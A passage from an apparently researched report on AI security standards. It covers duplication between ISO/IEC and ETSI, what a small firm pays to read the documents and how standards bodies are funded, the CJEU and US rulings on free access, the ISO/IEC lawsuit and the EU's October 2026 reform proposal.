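None of these accounts gives the number of people who complained or the hours they lost. If a specialist needs three days to read a draft and write useful comments, ten consultations a year would take 30 working days. As with committee work, large companies can spare the time more easily than small ones.

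The UK government plans to update its code and guide to match future ETSI standards, so that companies do not have to follow two diverging texts.

Duplication does more harm in some types of standard than in others. Competing tests for prompt injection can be useful while nobody knows which one best predicts real attacks, because laboratories can compare them. Competing definitions and incident formats are much less useful, since their value depends on everyone using the same ones. Committees with little time for coordination should therefore start with vocabulary and data formats.

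## What standards cost to read and the dispute over free access

Common definitions are useful only to people who can read them. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, while ETSI, the ITU and NIST let anyone download theirs for free. For years, courts and officials in Europe and the United States have considered whether the public should have to pay for standards that laws rely on.

### A small firm's reading list

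A ten-person firm that builds chatbots like the retailer's refund assistant would probably want four paid documents if a customer asked it to follow ISO/IEC's security standards.

| Document | What the firm needs it for | What it may have to read alongside |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for a certified security management system | ISO/IEC 27000 for definitions, 27002 for the controls |
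| ISO/IEC 27002 | Advice on carrying out the 93 controls | Specialised standards, for example on cloud services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI | ISO/IEC 22989 for AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems and defences | ISO/IEC 27002 for general controls |

ISO generally charges more for longer documents, and national bodies set their own prices for the editions they sell. If each document costs 200 Swiss francs, a round figure in the range ISO has charged for such documents, the four cost 800 francs. ISO/IEC have offered the two vocabularies, 27000 and 22989, for free. If the firm had to buy those too, the total would be 1,200 francs.

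Documents that are more technical can cost more. In its performance report for 2025, IEC (2026) recorded 13,992 publications sold through its online shop and gross sales of 6.4 million francs. That is about 457 francs per publication, although the sales figure may include other products.

The usual licence covers one person, who may not email the file to a colleague or put it on a shared drive. Six engineers would need six copies of each document, costing 4,800 francs at the assumed price, unless the firm bought a network licence. Copyright protects the wording of a standard but not the ideas in it, so the firm can write its own checklist. However, the checklist may be incomplete, and colleagues without a licence can't compare it with the original.

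These sums are small compared with the compliance costs that Kilian and colleagues reported. Price matters more to a firm that does not yet know whether a standard would help, because ISO's website shows the scope and definitions of most standards for free, but the firm has to pay to see the requirements.

The same firm could read EN 304 223, ETSI's guide to it and NIST's taxonomy of attacks for free. National bodies may sell their own editions of an ETSI standard that is free on ETSI's website. ETSI keeps the copyright in its documents, so they may not be free to reuse, whereas NIST's texts generally have no copyright protection in the United States.

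Free documents still have to be funded. ETSI relies mainly on contributions from its members, the ITU on contributions from states and companies, and NIST on US taxes. These examples show that a standards body can operate without selling documents, but not that ISO or the IEC could easily switch. ETSI's members pay for a direct say in its standards, which ISO does not offer to companies.

### What the sales pay for

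ISO and the IEC each get almost half their income from sales. The figures below, in millions of Swiss francs, come from the IEC's performance report and from ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, which covers 2024.

| Source of income | IEC, 2025 | ISO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and royalties | 17.2 (48%) | 22.0 (44%) |
| Membership fees | 13.2 (37%) | 22.6 (45%) |
| Conformity assessment | 5.2 (14%) | None listed |
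| Other, including funded projects | 0.5 (1%) | 5.3 (11%) |
| Total | 36.1 | 49.9 |

National bodies earn money from international standards too. They sell them and pay royalties to the international organisations in Geneva, and they receive a share of what others sell. IEC's audited accounts (IEC, 2026) show gross sales and royalties of 29.3 million francs in 2025, of which it passed 11.8 million, or 40%, to its national committees. National bodies also sell CEN and CENELEC standards, so free access would affect these bodies directly. How much they depend on sales varies by country.

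Very little of this money goes to the people who write the standards, since their employers usually pay for their time. The IEC says that 30,000 experts contribute to its work. If each gave ten days a year, at 500 euros a day, their time would be worth 150 million euros, more than three times the IEC's entire spending. Critics can fairly ask why the public should pay to read donated work.

But the experts need an organisation to support them. Without editors, ballots and a working document system, committees would work even more slowly. The IEC spent 39.5 million francs in 2025, including 7.2 million on staff who support standards development and about 11 million on IT and digitalisation, including IT staff. The rest went on things such as administration, travel, rent and conformity assessment. Some of the IT spending also helps committees, because experts draft and comment on standards online.

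### Effects on people who do not buy

Bezombes and colleagues had to judge many documents, especially drafts, by title alone, which is the clearest evidence that access is a problem. Buying every document with a promising title would be wasteful. Mavroyiannos and colleagues picked out 152 published standards by title, and 124 turned out to be irrelevant. If each had cost 200 francs, a team without a library subscription would have spent 30,400 francs, including 24,800 on the irrelevant ones. The real bill would have been lower because some of the documents came from ETSI, whose standards are free.

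Price may also affect which documents outsiders examine. Madhavan and colleagues audited three documents line by line, from NIST, the ICO and the EU, and all three are free. The team may have chosen them for other reasons, but a similar audit of ISO/IEC 27090 would require a licence for each of the five auditors, and the team could publish only short extracts from the provisions it criticised.

Open-source developers would still have a problem if standards were cheaper, because they work in public and need to quote a requirement beside the code or test that meets it. A volunteer who bought ISO/IEC 27002 could cite the number of a control but could not paste its text into a public repository, so others would have to trust the volunteer's reading or buy their own copies. Writing for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) argued in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*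 that open-source organisations would benefit significantly from the EU's planned reform of standardisation. That prediction covers the whole reform, and free access is only one part of it.

In poorer countries, 800 francs can be more than an engineer earns in a month. The IEC lets its 78 affiliate countries adopt many of its standards free of charge, and ISO spent 2.7 million francs on capacity building in 2024. Both schemes mainly help national bodies, and an engineer benefits only if the national body passes the documents on cheaply.

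Nobody seems to have measured how many AI developers ignore a standard because of its price, or whether their products are less secure as a result. Free access is evidently not enough to make a standard well known, since fewer than half of the British AI security companies that DSIT surveyed knew EN 304 223, which is free, in detail. A useful experiment would be to make one paid AI security standard free for a year and survey developers before and after. The survey would need to include people who had never bought a standard, because sales records cover only buyers.

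### The ruling on toy standards

In the leading European case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, citing an exception in the EU's access-to-documents regulation that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission, and the two organisations appealed.

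On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* and overturned the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. People must be able to find out what the law is, and a company or consumer may need the standard to tell whether a product complies. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, based on the rule of law and the principles of transparency and openness.

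The Court ruled on documents that the Commission holds and that somebody requests, so it did not order CEN to put its catalogue online. It also did not give readers permission to republish what they receive, abolish copyright in standards, or decide whether these four qualified for it. The judgment is therefore narrower than it may sound in Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, which summed it up as meaning that harmonised standards should be freely accessible.

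For AI security, the ruling matters mostly for standards that support the AI Act.

| Document | How people can read it | What the ruling changes |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Free from ETSI | Nothing |
| EN 18286, on quality management | For sale from national bodies | Access through the Commission, now that the standard is harmonised |
| prEN 18282, on cybersecurity | Open for public comment in 2026 | Nothing until the Commission cites the finished standard |
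| ISO/IEC 27001, 27090 and 42001 | For sale | Nothing, unless they become part of a harmonised standard |

A firm in the EU may therefore get free access to the rules for high-risk AI but still have to pay for the most detailed ISO/IEC guidance on attacks. Following a harmonised standard may also involve following part of another standard that is not harmonised. The ruling did not directly settle whether readers must have free access to that second standard, so they may still have to buy it.

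### Access and litigation since 2024

The Commission now gives access through a website. In a decision on one request, it explained that the applicant could obtain the standards through a link after logging in with an EU Login account (European Commission, 2025). The applicant had complained on 29 July 2024 that the deadline for a reply had passed, but did not receive a first reply until 13 November, three and a half months later.

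The Commission also cannot disclose a text it does not have, so a right of access to its files is less useful if standards bodies withhold texts. For EN ISO 14020, a 2001 standard on environmental labels, it held only the cover and foreword in English. CEN (2026) reported that the Commission has permanent access to its standards and drafts, but being able to consult a document is different from holding a copy to disclose. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, noted in *Common Specifications* that copyright concerns had kept some standards from reaching the Commission.

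On 6 December 2024 ISO and the IEC asked the EU court to annul the Commission's decision of 27 September to give applicants access to international standards that the two organisations own (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). An ISO text that CEN has adopted can be both an international standard that ISO sells worldwide and a harmonised standard that the Commission has to disclose. The toy case had concerned standards that CEN adopted. ISO and the IEC stood to lose more in the new case, because anyone in the world could read a free European copy instead of buying the international one.

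CircleID's *A threat to Europe's digital human rights stewardship* attacked the lawsuit as a threat to human rights and described the IEC and ISO as private Swiss publishing companies. This is unfair, because both are non-profit membership organisations. But the underlying complaint that people should be able to read the law they live under does not depend on that description.

The dispute could also lead international and European committees to duplicate more of each other's work. If every ISO/IEC text that becomes a harmonised standard is free to read, ISO and the IEC have a reason to stop the EU from using their texts. If they did, JTC 21 would have to write more of its own standards, and a firm selling in Europe and Asia would have two documents to follow.

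### The reform of October 2026

The Commission spent 2025 and much of 2026 preparing to replace the EU's standardisation regulation. At a European Economic and Social Committee hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, the Commission's head of standards policy, said that under the Court's rulings standards should be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). His description was broader than the 2024 judgment, which covered only harmonised standards.

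The proposal came on 6 October. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would make free access to standards developed under EU law part of the regulation and create dedicated repositories for them. A developer could look up a standard instead of requesting it and waiting for months. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and let the Commission make more use of outside specifications. The Commission expects the changes together to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

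The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) described the same plan for free access. Neither outlet mentioned an outcome in the ISO and IEC lawsuit or any money to replace lost sales. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still change the proposal, which has no legal force until they adopt it.

Interested groups have begun to press for changes. In *Shaping the Future of European Standardization*, CEN and CENELEC say they want any widening of access to protect copyright and support "sustainable financing". Orgalim, a federation of European technology manufacturers, had asked for a financially viable solution before the proposal came out. Its members buy many standards and would save money if these became free, but they also supply many of the experts and might have to pay higher membership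 fees. On 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other groups welcomed the proposal's aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), but called for stronger representation of small firms. In their view, free access to finished standards does not make up for having little say in what they contain.

### The American dispute

US authorities often make a private standard compulsory by naming it in a regulation without printing its text. Public.Resource.Org posted hundreds of these standards online, and in 2013 three standards organisations, including ASTM, sued it for copyright infringement. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* that non-commercial posting of standards that have become law was fair use, an exception to copyright.

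The American judges considered whether an outsider may publish a standard, and the European judges considered whether a public authority must disclose one. The American argument for access is stronger in one respect, because companies must obey the standards concerned, while a harmonised standard is voluntary. But fair use depends on the facts of each case, and the American ruling does not oblige a standards organisation to publish anything itself. The ruling has also had little effect on AI security so far, because the main American documents come from NIST and are already free.

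In the American case, the three organisations could not show the appeals court an economic analysis proving that Public.Resource.Org had harmed their market, although it had been posting standards for about 15 years. ASTM's sales had in fact risen. This does not prove that free copies are harmless, because laws often refer to old editions and professionals who need the latest one still have to buy it. An official repository of current standards would be a much closer substitute for buying them.

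### Testing the alternatives to sales

The IEC lists "disruption of the current business model if Standards become free of charge" first among its risks. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) treats intellectual property rights as essential to the system's financial health. *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (Fortuna, 2024) reported that the European judgment could curb a "lucrative business".

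Sales have not collapsed since then. The IEC's income from sales and royalties rose from 16.0 million francs in 2024 to 17.2 million in 2025, and ISO's rose slightly from 2023 to 2024. The number of publications sold in the IEC's own shop fell by 8% in 2025, but it had also fallen sharply in 2022, before the judgment. These figures are only weak evidence about the future, because the judgment covers a small part of each organisation's catalogue and readers have had to request the documents or log in to see them.

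The IEC's recent losses have another cause, which is that its spending grew by 43% between 2021 and 2025 while its income grew by 17%. Its secretary-general attributed record spending, in a year when income was also a record, largely to investment in IT and digital transformation. Even so, the IEC already loses 3.4 million francs a year on its operations and is badly placed to give up 17.2 million.

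Public funding could replace the revenue from sales. To make up for its own lost sales, the IEC would have to raise membership fees by about 130%. If governments also compensated the national committees for the 11.8 million francs they receive from the IEC, the bill would be 29 million francs a year, or an average of 326,000 for each of the 89 member countries. Germany or Japan could afford that, but it is a lot for a small country. The total also excludes what national committees earn from their own sales. Public funding would also give governments more influence, because they can cut a budget or change its conditions. NIST's documents are free, but an executive order was enough to make NIST replace the term "AI" in them.

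Read-only access is a compromise that standards bodies find easier to accept. CEN and CENELEC (2025) supported "free readability" with copyright protection in their response to the EU's single market strategy. Anyone could read a standard on screen, while companies would pay to download, search or share it. All ten people in the chatbot firm could then check a requirement themselves, although open-source developers still could not quote it at length. CEN reported that 31 national bodies already let people read and comment on drafts through online platforms.

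The cost of free on-screen access depends on how many buyers would settle for it instead of buying a copy. If the IEC lost 20% of its sales income, it would lose 3.4 million francs a year. That would double its operating loss unless it raised membership fees by 26% or spent less. Large companies would probably keep paying for network licences, and small firms that buy one or two documents would be the first to stop. Standards bodies could measure the effect by making a few AI standards free to read on screen and publishing the change in sales.

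Free summaries would cost standards bodies the least, but they would also be the least useful option for readers. An engineer could use IsecT's summary of ISO/IEC 27090 to decide whether to buy the standard, but could not work from it. A firm that needs to show conformity has to see the exact wording, because a summary can easily lose the difference between a requirement and a recommendation. EN 304 223, for example, requires keeping logs but only recommends analysing them.

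Standards bodies could also make some documents free and keep charging for others. In 2025 the IEC earned an average of about 1,400 francs in sales and royalties from each of its 12,450 standards. ISO earned about 850 francs from each of its 25,703 documents in 2024. These averages exclude what national bodies and resellers keep, and a popular standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 must earn far more. A format for incident reports would probably earn little, so ISO and the IEC could make it free with little loss of income, as they have done with some of their vocabularies.
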